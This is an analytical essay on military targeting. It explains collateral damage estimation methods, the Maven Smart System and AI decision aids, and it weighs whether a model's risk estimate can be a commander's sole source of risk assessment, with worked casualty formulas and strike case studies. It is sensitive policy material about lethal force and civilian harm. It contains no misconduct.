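# Human judgement and algorithmic risk estimates in military targeting: can a decision aid be the commander's sole source of risk assessment?

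## Commanders, strikes and the aids that inform them

In military targeting, a decision aid is any table, worksheet, model or software that informs a decision a person still formally makes. Armed forces use them before a strike to check what a place is, choose a weapon and estimate how many civilians the weapon may hurt. Some are printed tables, and a growing number are AI decision-support systems, which use machine learning or language models to find, rank or assess targets or courses of action but do not release weapons themselves. Many of these aids give the commander a risk estimate, which is a number or grade, produced by a stated method, for how likely and how large a harm is. Commanders are responsible for the strike whatever the estimate was, so it matters how far they can rely on it when judging the risk.

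### From objective to assessment

Many people work on a planned strike before a commander approves it. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018), the US doctrine for targeting across the armed services, divides the work into six phases. The Joint Targeting School's *Joint Targeting Staff Course Syllabus* (2026) lays out a ten-day course that still teaches the same phases, and NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for Joint Targeting* (2021) has a nearly identical cycle. The phases overlap in practice, and staffs go back to earlier ones as the situation changes.

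The commander first states what the operation should achieve, which kinds of target take priority and what would count as success. Intelligence analysts then study the enemy as a set of systems, such as air defence or fuel supply, and look for parts that are essential to a system and that an attack could reach. For each candidate, they build an electronic folder recording its location, its function and the evidence for both. If the commander sees a high risk that analysts have misread a candidate, or that civilians also use it, the commander can ask the wider intelligence agencies to vet it. The decision stays with the commander. The Joint Chiefs describe the agencies' answer as a way to clarify the risk and the uncertainty, but say it does not reduce the risk or share it out.

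The next step is validation, which checks that the target serves the commander's objectives and that attacking it would comply with the law of war and the rules of engagement. In NATO, a board chaired by the commander or a delegate does this with support from operations, intelligence and legal staff. Targets that pass go on a target list. A separate no-strike list records places, such as hospitals and schools, that forces may not attack unless someone formally changes their status.

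In the third phase, targeting staff match weapons to the target, a task the US military calls weaponeering. They enter the target's size, shape and hardness and the height and angle of the attack into models that calculate the expected damage or the number of weapons needed. Specially trained analysts also prepare a collateral damage estimate, which uses the US military's standard method to judge likely harm to civilians and civilian objects near the target. The Joint Chiefs warn that an estimate holds only for one pairing of weapon and target under particular conditions, and that minor changes can make it inaccurate. They also say that where civilians may die, the decision to authorise the strike or refer it to a higher authority must not come "solely through a mechanistic or numeric process". US doctrine therefore rules out a number alone as grounds for approval. How much else a commander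 needs, and where it should come from when time is short, is harder to settle.

For the fourth phase, the commander's decision, staff condense all this into a file that summarises the target folder and gives the expected weapon effects, the collateral damage estimate for each type of weapon and the odds that the attacking force gets through. The commander approves, rejects or amends the list of targets. A legal adviser (in US forces, a judge advocate) advises on the law and the rules of engagement but does not make the decision, and civil affairs staff advise on civilians and protected sites. NATO delegates the authority to approve strikes according to the set of targets, the risk and the level of collateral damage. US commanders must refer a target to the secretary of defense or the president when they expect collateral damage above set criteria.

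Units then plan the mission in detail. Before carrying it out, they check that the target still matters and is still at the location recorded in the target folder. Afterwards, analysts assess the damage, including harm to civilians, and recommend whether to strike again.

All of this depends on positive identification, which means reasonable certainty, based on observation and analysis, that what is being attacked is the intended military target. NATO divides positive identification into the target's location and its function. Information about function can go out of date even when the coordinates are still correct. In February 2026, for example, a US strike killed at least 168 people at a school in Minab, Iran. The school had been inside the perimeter of a naval compound until a wall appeared between 2013 and 2016, according to satellite analysis cited in *Deadly Iran school strike casts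 shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026).

Analysts who estimate casualties mostly rely on others to identify the target. The Joint Chiefs of Staff instruction that governs these estimates, *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2015), reworded the first question of the method to make clear that positive identification is not primarily the estimating analyst's job. Each regional or functional command sets its own identification procedures. A low casualty estimate is therefore no evidence that a building is what the target folder lists it as. *The overlooked importance of intelligence analysis in IHL* (IHL is international humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict) argues that a commander's reasonable decision also depends on a fair evaluation of the sources, data and methods behind an intelligence assessment, not only of its conclusion.

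### Planned strikes and strikes decided in minutes

The sequence above describes deliberate targeting, in which staff already know the target exists and prepare an attack on it, either for a fixed time or for whenever it can be found. Dynamic targeting deals with what turns up or changes during the current period of operations, usually 24 hours, such as when a missile launcher comes out of a tunnel or a wanted commander's phone comes back on.

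Dynamic targeting has six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. Most of the burden falls on the fourth, in which staff must validate the target, check it against the no-strike list and the rules of engagement, estimate collateral damage, choose a weapon and obtain approval. Where a single aircraft carries both sensors and weapons, its crew may complete nearly all the steps with a much shorter approval process. The Joint Chiefs of Staff ask for the same general standards of diligence as in a planned strike, but they accept that staff may not describe the target in the same detail before the attack. To compensate, they recommend coordinating and deciding as much as possible in advance, and having the senior commander state beforehand how much risk subordinates may take.

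The value of a decision aid depends on how much time the commander has. With a week, a commander can weigh its estimate alongside many other documents and send a drone to look again, but if there are only minutes to decide, the estimate, the map and the people in the room may be all that is available.

### The three risks

A commander deciding on a strike weighs three risks. Risk to the mission is the chance that the strike fails, or that holding back lets the enemy do what the strike would have stopped. Risk to the force is the chance of losing the people and equipment that carry out the attack, or of hitting friendly troops. Risk to civilians covers death, injury, and damage to homes and the services people depend on. Lowering one risk often raises another. For example, an extra hour of surveillance may show whether families are living in a building, but it also gives a missile crew inside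 an hour to leave or fire.

Doctrine gives no fixed formula for weighing speed against risk to civilians and friendly forces. The Joint Chiefs give the example of an enemy's weapons of mass destruction. In a major campaign, a commander may be able to accept more of both risks to act quickly, while in a limited operation the risk of collateral damage may call for slower and more detailed coordination.

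Staffs also use different tools to measure the three risks. Weapon-effect models estimate whether a bomb, once dropped, will have the intended effect, while attrition models estimate whether the aircraft will survive to drop it. Collateral damage estimates cover the risk to civilians. None of these tools weighs one risk against another, and a commander who relies entirely on one estimate has not examined the other two risks.

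### What counts as a decision aid

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC)'s *Frequently asked questions* on military AI distinguishes autonomous weapons from decision aids. An autonomous weapon system, once someone activates it, can select and engage targets without further human intervention, while an AI decision-support system processes large amounts of data to assist people who decide. The distinction does not depend on how sophisticated the system is. A munition with a crude sensor can be an autonomous weapon, and software that searches the satellite images of a whole country is a decision aid so long as a person picks the target and orders the strike.

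US officials describe their own systems as advisory. The defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, told senators that "AI is not making lethal decisions", as Lyngaas reported in *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI*, and a Pentagon official said the human operator and the chain of command are responsible for lawful use. These statements establish who formally makes the decision, but not how much of the deciding that person does.

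The simplest aids fit on paper. The 2015 instruction of the Joint Chiefs of Staff contains a population density table, a worksheet for estimating casualties and a quick guide. It is based on a separate set of reference tables that give a radius of unintended harm for each weapon. US commanders must apply this method when they weigh proportionality, the legal rule against attacks whose expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. However, the method's figure may not decide the matter alone. Similarly, the French armed forces' centre for joint doctrine (CICDE, 2014) presents collateral damage estimation as a tool for supporting decisions and not as a restrictive framework.

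Software models of blast and damage come next in complexity, followed by AI decision-support systems. AI answers are harder for a person to check. An analyst can trace a figure from a printed table back to its row and ask whether that row fits the case. But a model trained to recognise vehicles from millions of labelled images gives a label and perhaps a confidence score, without a comparable entry for the analyst to check.

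### The Maven Smart System

The current US example is the Maven Smart System, a software platform that the data company Palantir builds for the Pentagon. It came out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon began in 2017 to apply machine learning to drone footage. Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (2026) reports that all US combatant commands (the headquarters that run operations for a region or a function) now use the system, and that officials have extended it to logistics and budget data. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) quotes a senior official who put the number of users at over 100,000, up from about 50,000 in January. Another senior official quoted there credited the system with helping US forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days of war with Iran.

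The fullest public description of Maven is *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a research institute in Washington. Maven takes in satellite images, drone video, radar, intercepted signals and documents. The version at US Central Command, which covers the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources in 2024. Analysts used to collect such material from separate terminals, sometimes as printouts. Drew Cukor, the first director of Project Maven, recalled that they spent about 97 per cent of their time gathering data and 3 per cent analysing it.

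Maven shows its users a map. Computer-vision models, which recognise objects in images, scan video and satellite feeds and draw a yellow box around each potential target. Blue outlines mark friendly forces and no-strike zones, according to Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon formalizes Palantir's Maven AI as a core military system*. A user can review the label, select the target and see which aircraft or other weapons are within reach. The software compares these options by time to strike, distance and fuel, and can also propose and rank them. The user then picks one, orders the strike and watches the result in the same interface. A person makes each of these choices, so Maven remains a decision aid, but the software has already produced many of the options.

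With the addition of large language models, the technology behind chatbots, analysts can ask the system questions in ordinary English and get back an assessment of the enemy's intentions or possible courses of action. The models can also search thousands of detections from the computer-vision systems for patterns over time. Other tools let users question documents they upload or build their own assistants. Anthropic's Claude was the language model in use when the war with Iran began. The Pentagon then moved to drop it after a dispute over limits on its use, and CSIS found it unclear which company's model would replace it. Risk is harder to judge from a recommended course of action than from a yellow box around a single object, which an analyst can check against the picture underneath. The recommendation may combine many such identifications in a few fluent sentences, and separating them takes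 time.

Much of this account comes from Palantir's own documentation and from demonstrations by the company and the Pentagon, which show the system working as intended. CSIS concludes that Maven can speed up targeting without loss of rigour, but its figures cover speed and staff numbers, and none measures how often the labels were right.

Other armed forces have comparable systems. Ukraine's Delta combines drone video, satellite images and reports from units on a shared digital map. Israel's military has used a system called the Gospel to propose buildings as targets and, according to Israeli journalists, another called Lavender to mark individuals as suspected militants.

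### The question

In an invented case, a commander's screen shows a building that the database lists as a barracks. The collateral damage estimate for the proposed bomb is one civilian casualty. Trucks are loading outside, and the staff think the soldiers will be gone in ten minutes. The listing depends on an analyst who may have last looked at the building years ago, and the casualty estimate depends on assumptions about who is usually inside at this hour. The commander could approve the strike on what the screen shows, or use some of the ten minutes to ask when anyone last checked the building or whether a drone can look at the courtyard. Asking could mean losing the target, and a vivid but misleading image could lead the commander to reject a sound estimate. Can the decision aid be the commander's sole source of risk assessment here? If not, what else does the commander need, and would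 it improve the judgement or only slow it down?

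## How a collateral damage estimate is made and what it leaves out

The figure of one civilian casualty on that commander's screen would come from a procedure that a trained analyst can carry out with printed tables and a calculator. The fullest public account is the Joint Chiefs of Staff's 2015 instruction, CJCSI 3160.01B. The Pentagon has since revised it several times, issuing version D in 2021, and the Joint Targeting School's *Collateral Damage Estimation Qualification Course Syllabus* (2026) cites a version E dated 31 July 2024. Particular rules have changed, but the school still teaches the same five levels of analysis.

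Analysts qualify through a five-day course with two exams, and must score at least 80 per cent in each. The course introduces the software only after the exams, in an hour that does not count towards qualification. NATO and the armed forces of Canada, France, Australia and the Netherlands teach from the same material. US Central Command told Defense Daily, a trade publication, that the method is neither an algorithm nor a computer program, and that the software needs direct input from trained analysts.

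### Five questions and five levels

Analysts organise the work around five questions:

1. Has someone positively identified the target?
2. Are there civilians, protected places, human shields or environmental hazards within range of the weapon's effects?
3. Could a different weapon, or a different way of using it, reduce the harm and still accomplish the mission?
4. If not, how many civilian casualties will the attack probably cause?
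5. Would that harm be excessive compared with the expected military advantage, and does a higher commander need to decide?

The wording has hardly changed since the Joint Staff's *Joint Targeting Cycle and Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology (CDM)* (2009), a briefing on the method's first version. The tables and formulas help answer the middle three questions. The first is a yes-or-no question, and the fifth requires a judgement of proportionality, which no formula in the method produces.

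To answer the second and third questions, analysts mark out a collateral hazard area around the target. They look up the collateral effects radius of the weapon or class of weapon in the reference tables. This radius is the distance beyond which the risk of harm falls below a set limit. The hazard area is everything within that distance of the aimpoint or of the target's outline. If the area contains no civilian building or other object of concern, the result is "low" and the analysis stops. If it does, the result is "high", and analysts move to the next level and try a more restricted choice of weapon, which usually has a smaller radius.

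| Level | Weapon the analyst assumes | Limit on harm outside the hazard area | What a low result permits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Almost any conventional weapon in the US inventory | Under 10% probability of serious wounds | Any of those weapons |
| 2 | Any precision-guided weapon of a general type | Under 10% probability of serious wounds | Precision-guided weapons of that type |
| 3 | One warhead, with a stated fuse setting | Under 10% probability of serious wounds | That warhead, or one with a smaller radius |
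| 4 | One warhead, normally exploding underground or inside the target | Under 1% structural damage | That warhead with that fuse setting |
| 5 | The weapon chosen at the earlier levels | None: the analyst estimates casualties | A strike, sometimes only at certain hours |

Each successive level allows a strike closer to civilians but leaves the attacking force fewer options. A bomb that explodes underground throws fewer fragments but may damage the target less. Some targets go to level 5 regardless of the radius. These include dual-use facilities, which serve both military and civilian purposes, and targets where the enemy is holding human shields.

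"Low" means different things at different levels. At level 1 it means that almost no weapon would have anything of concern within reach. At level 4, the Joint Chiefs describe a low result for a guided bomb as a slightly elevated risk. At level 5 it means only that the casualty estimate does not exceed the casualty cut-off value, the number of expected civilian casualties above which a strike needs approval from a higher authority. If that number were ten, a strike with nine expected casualties would count as low. Commanders who see only the word "low" cannot tell which meaning applies, so they also need the level and the casualty figure.

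When a target appears suddenly, there may be no certified analyst available. A forward air controller, an artillery observer or the aircrew then makes a "field" estimate, usually over the radio. The Joint Chiefs call this a degraded form of the method that can increase risk, and they do not normally authorise level 4 analysis for field estimates.

### What the thresholds measure

At the first three levels, the limit is a probability of less than 10 per cent that fragments or another main effect of the weapon will seriously wound a person. The estimate assumes that this person is standing, unprotected, in a summer-weight uniform on open rolling ground. The line is drawn where the risk is considered acceptable, so even with a low result, someone just outside it can face a nearly one in ten chance of a serious wound. Distance and walls reduce that risk.

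Level 4 sets its limit by damage to a building instead of injury to a person. The Joint Chiefs word the limit in two ways, as less than 1 per cent fractional structural damage and as less than a 1 per cent probability of such damage. They reason that casualties indoors mostly result from collapse or debris, so an intact building should mean few casualties. This works only if civilians are indoors, which the Joint Chiefs assume because nobody can predict where passers-by will be. Analysts must still account for foreseeable crowds, such as at a football match. The Joint Chiefs also concede that the effects of debris thrown by the blast had not been characterised, even though forces had seen in operations that it was a significant hazard.

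Every radius also contains an allowance for missing. Delivery error (CE90) is the radius of the circle around the aimpoint in which 90 per cent of the weapons should land. Target location error (TLE90) is the corresponding distance for the coordinates: 90 per cent of the time, the target's true position lies within it. The total error is the root sum square of the two:

TE90 = √(CE90² + TLE90²)

In an invented example, a delivery error of 6 metres and a location error of 8 metres give a total error of 10 metres. Better guidance that halved the delivery error to 3 metres would reduce the total only to about 8.5 metres, because most of it comes from the location error.

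### Counting casualties

Analysts produce a number of casualties only at level 5. For each building or open area that the weapon's effects reach, they multiply length by width by number of floors. They then estimate, in steps of 5 per cent, how much of that area lies inside the hazard area, and apply a formula:

casualties = (affected area in square feet ÷ 1,000) × people per 1,000 square feet × casualty factor

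The casualty factor has only two values. Analysts use 1.0, which counts everyone in the affected area as injured or killed, for people outdoors and for buildings that extend into the inner half of the hazard radius. They use 0.25 for buildings that only the outer half touches. In the 2009 Joint Staff briefing's example, the target is a bridge with a football stadium, a restaurant and a garage around it. Two of the three get a factor of 1.0 and the other gets 0.25.

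The density comes from a table that lists kinds of place, such as village houses, hospitals, restaurants and foundries, with separate columns for day, night and special events. The columns are blank in the released instruction because each regional command fills in its own figures, so the densities in the following example are invented.

Suppose that a building of 10,000 square feet (about 930 square metres) stands near the target, and the weapon's effects reach half of it, all in the outer half of the radius. The database lists it as a warehouse, with one person per 1,000 square feet:

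(5,000 ÷ 1,000) × 1 × 0.25 = 1.25 casualties

Analysts round the total up, so the commander sees 2. Now suppose that the database lists the same building as a school, with 30 people per 1,000 square feet:

(5,000 ÷ 1,000) × 30 × 0.25 = 37.5 casualties

The commander now sees 38, although the bomb, the distance and the walls are the same. If the warehouse had stood a few metres closer, inside the inner half of the radius, the factor of 1.0 would have raised the first result from 1.25 to 5. A wrong entry in the database can therefore change the estimate far more than a wrong measurement on the map, and no one can detect it by checking the arithmetic.

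The estimate also depends on the time of day. If it exceeds the cut-off by day but not by night, the analyst can still return a low result with the restriction "night attack only". That makes sense for a school that empties in the afternoon, but if displaced families have started sleeping in the classrooms, a night attack would hit the school while they are inside. The Joint Chiefs let analysts replace the table's densities with what surveillance shows about people's daily routines, but say such an estimate is valid only while the surveillance is kept up to date. They also tell staff never to present a level 5 result as a precise "casualty count".

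### What the estimate leaves out

The Joint Chiefs openly state what the method excludes. Analysts do not count passers-by, such as drivers and pedestrians, unless they can predict their presence with reasonable certainty. They assume that every weapon and its guidance system will work, and do not allow for a pilot changing the planned attack. They leave out secondary explosions, such as those from ammunition stored in the target, because nobody can measure or predict them consistently.

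The weapon data also generally assume rolling ground and soft soil, so on flat open ground the true radius can be significantly larger than the one in the table. Some weapons, including tank guns and aircraft guns of up to 105 mm, need no estimate, on the grounds that the danger comes more from where the rounds scatter than from the explosion of each one. The Joint Chiefs forbid units to use the method for live-fire training because it accepts more risk than they would tolerate in an exercise.

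The estimate can also leave out people inside the target building. At level 5, analysts count the people in the buildings and open areas around the target, but they count those inside the target only if it is a dual-use facility or if intelligence reports human shields there. When the target folder describes a purely military building, the worksheet has no line for its occupants, because they are presumed to be the enemy.

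A strike in Mosul, Iraq, on 17 March 2017 involved several of these gaps. According to Defense Daily's account of the military's investigation, a US aircraft dropped a guided bomb on two snipers on the second floor of a house. The bomb had a delayed fuse, which normally protects people outside by containing the explosion. The bomb set off explosives that Islamic State had planted, and more than 100 civilians inside died. The officer who approved the strike did not know the civilians were there, and the investigator, Brigadier General Matthew Isler, concluded that the officer would have refused had he known.

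The planners had not made even an informal estimate just before the strike. The approving officer explained that the snipers were threatening Iraqi troops within 65 metres, and that earlier observation had suggested few civilians were in the building. Bad weather had prevented video surveillance of the house for two days. The political scientist John Emery called this negligent, and argued that the planners had assumed away a risk that was plain from their own earlier assessments and the nature of urban fighting. The case is poor evidence about the formula, because nobody applied it. But a formal estimate based on the same information would probably also have been too low, because the occupancy figure was wrong and the method did not cover the planted explosives.

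### When the target is the wrong one

The most serious omission arises from the first question, which is whether anyone has positively identified the target. If nobody has, the analyst must stop. If someone has, the analyst treats the identification as certain, although the standard is only "reasonable certainty". The casualty estimate therefore doesn't account for any remaining doubt about the target's identity.

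In a footnote to that question, the Joint Chiefs state that "most collateral damage incidents result from target misidentification", an error the estimate does not account for. They give no figures, so the footnote doesn't show how often forces strike the wrong target.

A simple sum shows how much this can matter. Suppose that a strike will cause 1.25 civilian casualties if the target is what the folder lists, and 100 if it is really a building full of civilians. Suppose also that there is a 3 per cent chance of the second case. All three numbers are invented. The expected number of casualties is:

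(0.97 × 1.25) + (0.03 × 100) = 1.21 + 3.00 ≈ 4.2

The worksheet still gives 1.25, which rounds up to 2. More than two-thirds of the expected harm comes from the 3 per cent chance of misidentification. Once that chance passes about 1.2 per cent, misidentification contributes more to the expected harm than the blast and fragments the analyst modelled.

The sum can also help staff decide how to spend their remaining time. A smaller bomb that halved the harm to the surroundings would reduce the total from 4.2 to about 3.6. Another look at the building that halved the chance of error would reduce it to about 2.7. But in a dense city, with a target that several sources had confirmed that morning, the smaller bomb might well reduce the total more.

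An average of 4.2 also poorly describes what will happen. Out of 100 such strikes, 97 would cause about one casualty each and three would be catastrophes. A commander could approve dozens of them, find every estimate roughly correct, and grow more confident in the method without testing its weakest assumption.

In August 2021, a US drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians, seven of them children. Six drones had followed a white Toyota for eight hours, and analysts feared that the containers in it held explosives. The driver was an aid worker bringing water to his family. Larry Lewis, a researcher at the non-profit CNA who had studied civilian casualties for the Joint Staff, said that the strike fitted a typical pattern of misidentification and passing civilians, according to Defense Daily (2021). Misidentification happens before the estimate is made, and the estimate excludes passing civilians.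 Lewis also described cases from an earlier study of drone strikes in which an operator or analyst knew that civilians were present, but the information never reached the commander.

### How estimates compare with outcomes

Engineers would normally test such a method by comparing its predictions with results. Lewis and a co-author argued in Just Security's *Civilian Casualties* in 2018 that nobody had done this for the collateral damage estimate, although a Joint Staff study of civilian casualties had called for it in 2010. They did not claim to know whether the estimates were too low or too high. Correcting estimates that were too low would save lives, while estimates that were too high in some situations would mean that commanders were holding back unnecessarily.

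The Pentagon replied, according to Defense Daily, that the process is rigorous, that staff routinely update it with weapons and strike analysis, and that statistics on how well the software performs are unnecessary. Lewis responded that such statistics were both practical and needed, because he and others saw differences between predicted and actual harm. He pointed especially to strikes on buildings, which kept causing casualties that nobody had anticipated when approving the strikes. The Pentagon's updates may well make the radius tables more accurate, but checking the occupancy figures requires finding out afterwards who was inside the building.

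In *U.S. Department of Defense Civilian Casualty Policies and Procedures*, McNerney, Tarini and colleagues (2022), a team from the research organisations RAND and CNA, reviewed the military's records for Congress. They found that civilian harm is inherently hard to detect in air campaigns, particularly under collapsed buildings, and that the data behind the military's assessments can be incomplete. They cite a Joint Staff review covering 2015 to 2017, in which reports from outside the military accounted for 58 per cent of the civilian casualties that the Pentagon identified.

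Without the outside reports, the Pentagon would have counted only 42 per cent of the casualties it eventually accepted. If the accepted total was the true one, perfectly accurate estimates would have looked more than twice as high as they should have been when checked against the military's own observations alone. The true total may have been even larger, since outside groups often gave much higher figures than the Pentagon did.

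A low estimate can also discourage staff from looking for civilian deaths after a strike, and if they miss a death, the estimate is recorded as correct. RAND's *Trying to Forestall the Next Civilian Casualty Horror* (2022) describes this reluctance to look as confirmation bias. Staff who judged the risk to be low before the strike see little reason to search for evidence they do not expect to exist. In one case the report recounts, the military declared reports of civilian deaths not credible because it had no video of them, but its aircraft could not have filmed people crushed inside buildings.

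Studies of whole battles focus less on the formula than on the information analysts put into it. A RAND study of the 2017 battle for Raqqa, Syria, found that conditions on the ground and a lack of good intelligence were the major causes of civilian casualties (reported in Military Times, *Pentagon policies don't do enough to prevent harm to civilians*, 2022). The researchers also found that the Pentagon had followed its own policies and procedures, which were evidently not enough to prevent those casualties.

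Defenders of the method can reasonably reply that it errs on the side of caution. The Joint Chiefs call the result a conservative characterisation of the risk, and several steps support that description. The table radii are rounded up and, for guided weapons, allow for the least accurate guidance system that the warhead might carry. Analysts start from standard maximum densities for each activity, round the final total up, and give a target with several aimpoints the result of the worst one. For a building that has been under surveillance for weeks, in terrain like that of the weapons tests, the estimate may well be too high.

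But each of these margins enlarges something the analyst already counts. In the example of the doubtful target, the estimate of 1.25 would have to be more than three times too high before its built-in caution covered the expected 4.2. Other assumptions can make the estimate too low, such as that civilians stay indoors at level 4 or that the soil under the target is soft. The comparison Lewis has been asking for would show whether the method is cautious overall.

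### When a learned model supplies the inputs

An AI decision-support system can supply several of the inputs: what kind of place a building is, how many people use it, and whether the vehicle outside is a missile launcher. The estimate is still calculated the same way, but the inputs contain different kinds of errors.

A model usually attaches a confidence score to each label, for example "barracks, 0.97". The model computes this score from the image, and people have to test whether it matches how often the labels are correct. A model is well calibrated if, for example, about 97 per cent of the labels it scores at 0.97 are correct. To check this, testers group many past labels by score and compare each group with answers they have verified by other means.

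The screen shows 0.97 whether 970 or 900 out of 1,000 such labels are right. If 970 are right, the chance of error is 3 per cent and the earlier sum remains 4.2 expected casualties. If only 900 are right, the chance of error is 10 per cent and the sum rises to about 11.1.

A model that is well calibrated on average can also be badly calibrated in the cases that matter. Suppose that 900 of the 1,000 buildings have never changed use and the model labels 99 per cent of them correctly, while the other 100 have recently changed use and it labels only 79 per cent correctly. The model then labels 970 buildings correctly (891 plus 79) and passes the test, but its chance of error for a former barracks that now houses families is 21 per cent. Testers can find this only if they think to examine recently changed buildings separately and have enough of them.

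Calibration can also fail when a model moves from its training data to the battlefield. The images may differ because of snow, rubble, a new camera or an enemy who has learned which features the model uses. It can fail even when the images are just as good, if a smaller share of the buildings are military. For example, a model might correctly flag 97 per cent of military buildings and wrongly flag 3 per cent of civilian ones. In a test set of 500 military and 500 civilian buildings, it would flag 485 military and 15 civilian buildings, so 97 per cent of its flags would be right. In a city district with 100 military and 900 civilian buildings, it would flag 97 military and 27 civilian buildings, so only 78 per cent of its flags would be right, even though its error rates had not changed.

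Agreement between two sources is weaker evidence when they share errors. Two independent checks that each wrongly pass 3 per cent of civilian buildings would both pass the same one only about 9 times in 10,000. But a model that learned its labels from the same database that lists the target may repeat the database's mistakes. The chance that both are wrong is then closer to 3 per cent, about 33 times as high, yet their agreement still looks like confirmation to the commander.

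Learned models could also improve these estimates. Lewis and his co-author proposed in Just Security that the Pentagon use machine learning for this purpose and to anticipate where civilians would be. They noted that the military puts more resources into identifying combatants than into finding out how civilians live. A model that counted the people entering a building each evening could improve on the density table by replacing a regional average with an observation.

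According to the Department of War's *Annual Report on the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence* (2026), the centre developed a layer of civilian data for the Maven Smart System and a prototype AI assistant that helps staff analyse such data. In an exercise, the assistant cut by 97 per cent the time that civil affairs staff needed to validate information about civilians. The report gives no error rate for the information they validated.

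To calibrate any of these tools for war, testers need verified wartime data, including what a building turned out to be and who was in it. According to the same report, work on a central repository of civilian-harm information stalled in the 2025 fiscal year after the data project behind it ended, and the centre's staff fell from about 40 people to nine.

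## What "sole source" means, and the case for trusting the model

A commander can treat a decision aid as the sole source of risk assessment in at least five ways, and an argument against one may not apply to the others. The table applies each to the invented barracks case, in which the estimate is one civilian casualty and trucks are loading outside.

| The aid is the commander's... | In the barracks case |
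|---|---|
| only input | The commander reads the estimate and does not look at the drone video or ask the legal adviser. |
| input that always prevails | The commander reads everything, hears an analyst's doubts about the building and follows the estimate anyway, as on every other occasion. |
| only ground for approving | The commander orders the strike because the estimate is low, and has no other reason. |
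| only ground for refusing or delaying | The estimate comes back as 12, and the commander calls off the strike without asking what the soldiers will do next. |
| only source for one component | The commander takes the reach of the bomb's fragments from a reference table and learns everything else elsewhere. |

A commander can avoid relying on a risk estimate in one way while still relying on it in another. If a commander reads ten documents before every strike but always follows the estimate, the estimate alone determines the decision. A commander who would never approve a strike just because the estimated risk is low may still refuse one just because it is high.

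Commanders ordinarily rely on a single source for one component of a risk assessment. Nobody in a headquarters can test how far a bomb throws fragments, so the commander takes the figure from reference tables. The Joint Chiefs of Staff require every US estimate to use the radii in these tables, and staff who have devised their own way to reduce the harm may present it only alongside the authorised techniques. If a strike could release a toxic plume that staff cannot prevent, the Defense Threat Reduction Agency models the plume, and staff add the agency's casualty figure to their own. For dams and raised canals, the Naval Oceanographic Office supplies the casualty figure.

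These are narrow questions that specialists can study in advance. Staff must explain to the commander the assumptions and uncertainties behind any technique they used to reduce the estimate, and point out the added risk if they had no imagery less than 90 days old. The dispute is about the other four kinds of reliance, in which the aid's output replaces the commander's judgement about the strike as a whole.

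### How much weight doctrine gives the estimate

In their 2015 instruction, the Joint Chiefs write that the method and its products are "not the only input" to a commander's decision. Their examples of other factors are operational objectives, the desired end state, the law of war, the rules of engagement, the characteristics of the target, risk to friendly forces and strategic risk. A US commander therefore has to consider more than the estimate. Any of these factors, alone or in combination, may outweigh it, although the Joint Chiefs add that collateral damage may be the overriding issue in some circumstances.

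The Joint Chiefs rule out a number alone as grounds for approval, and they also say that commanders should not use the method as the "sole justification to impede or delay fires on a legal military target". They do not intend the method to deny commanders targets that appear suddenly, and they say it does not limit the right of self-defence.

Even read broadly, this rule does not let a commander ignore a high estimate. The law forbids excessive civilian harm even when the target is military, and a high estimate is evidence of such harm. A commander who refuses to kill 30 civilians to destroy one truck has two grounds, the estimate and the small value of the truck. The rule excludes a refusal based on the estimate alone, without considering what the strike would achieve.

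An estimate can still delay a strike by itself. If it exceeds the casualty cut-off value, the case goes to a higher authority, regardless of the local commander's own view. Formally, the estimate only determines who decides, but if the target is about to leave, the delay may have the same effect as a refusal.

In French doctrine, a central purpose of the method is to determine who decides on a strike. CICDE's *Collateral Damage Estimation* (2014) uses the same five levels of analysis as the US method and matches each to a level of command, so a riskier strike needs approval from someone more senior. If a strike fails a criterion at one of the first four levels, the commander designated for that level may not authorise it, and staff must continue to the next. The estimate itself neither authorises nor prohibits fire, so commanders may disagree with what it seems to favour, but they may not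 skip it. CICDE warns that failing to follow the procedure, even unintentionally, could expose the responsible authority to severe military or criminal penalties.

The French method also depends on what probability of injuring or killing civilians the defence staff decide is acceptable before analysts begin to calculate. The staff may choose, for example, 0.1, 1 or 10 per cent, and may set a different figure for each theatre of operations. Analysts then hold the risk at that figure through the first four levels by restricting the weapon more and more tightly. A strike that passes at 10 per cent might fail at 0.1 per cent, even with the same bomb and the same houses nearby.

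### The argument for deferring to the model

Doctrine could be wrong to leave the commander so much freedom. Much research suggests that people who treat a good model's answer as one input among many often end up with a worse answer. Applied to targeting, the argument has four premises:

1. Given the same evidence, a statistical rule usually predicts at least as well as an expert.
2. Experts are inconsistent, and a rule is not.
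3. When people can overrule a model that is better than they are, the combined result is usually worse than the model's own.
4. A commander who judges the risk of a strike is making a prediction.

If all four are true, a commander with a good model should adopt its estimate and leave it alone.

Researchers have been comparing formulas with experts for almost a century. Recht (2025), in *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making*, describes the sociologist Ernest Burgess's work with the Illinois parole board in the 1920s. Burgess scored each man 0 or 1 on 21 factors, such as the type of offence and whether he had ever held a job, and added up the scores. Of the 68 men with at least 16 factors in their favour, one committed another crime, compared with 19 of the 25 men with fewer than five.

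Burgess also compared his score with the forecasts of two prison psychiatrists, using the records of 1,000 men. The psychiatrists' forecasts that a man would keep to his parole were right 85 and 80 per cent of the time, compared with 86 per cent for the score. Their forecasts of a violation were right 30 and 51 per cent of the time, compared with 51 per cent for the score. The psychiatrists could answer "uncertain", while the score gave a forecast for every man.

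The psychologist Paul Meehl collected about a dozen more such comparisons in a 1954 book and concluded that, for questions of this kind, the statistical method would never do worse than the expert. In 1979 another psychologist, Robyn Dawes, argued that the formula need not be a good one, because formulas that gave every factor equal weight, as Burgess's did, still tended to predict better than experts.

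*Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) pooled 136 studies of human health and behaviour and found that mechanical methods were about 10 per cent more accurate than experts on average. Depending on the analysis, they did substantially better in 33 to 47 per cent of the studies, while the experts did so in only 6 to 16 per cent. In many studies the two were about equal, and a formula that only equals an expert is still cheaper and faster. None of the studies concerned targeting, so they support the argument only if estimating risk in war is a similar task.

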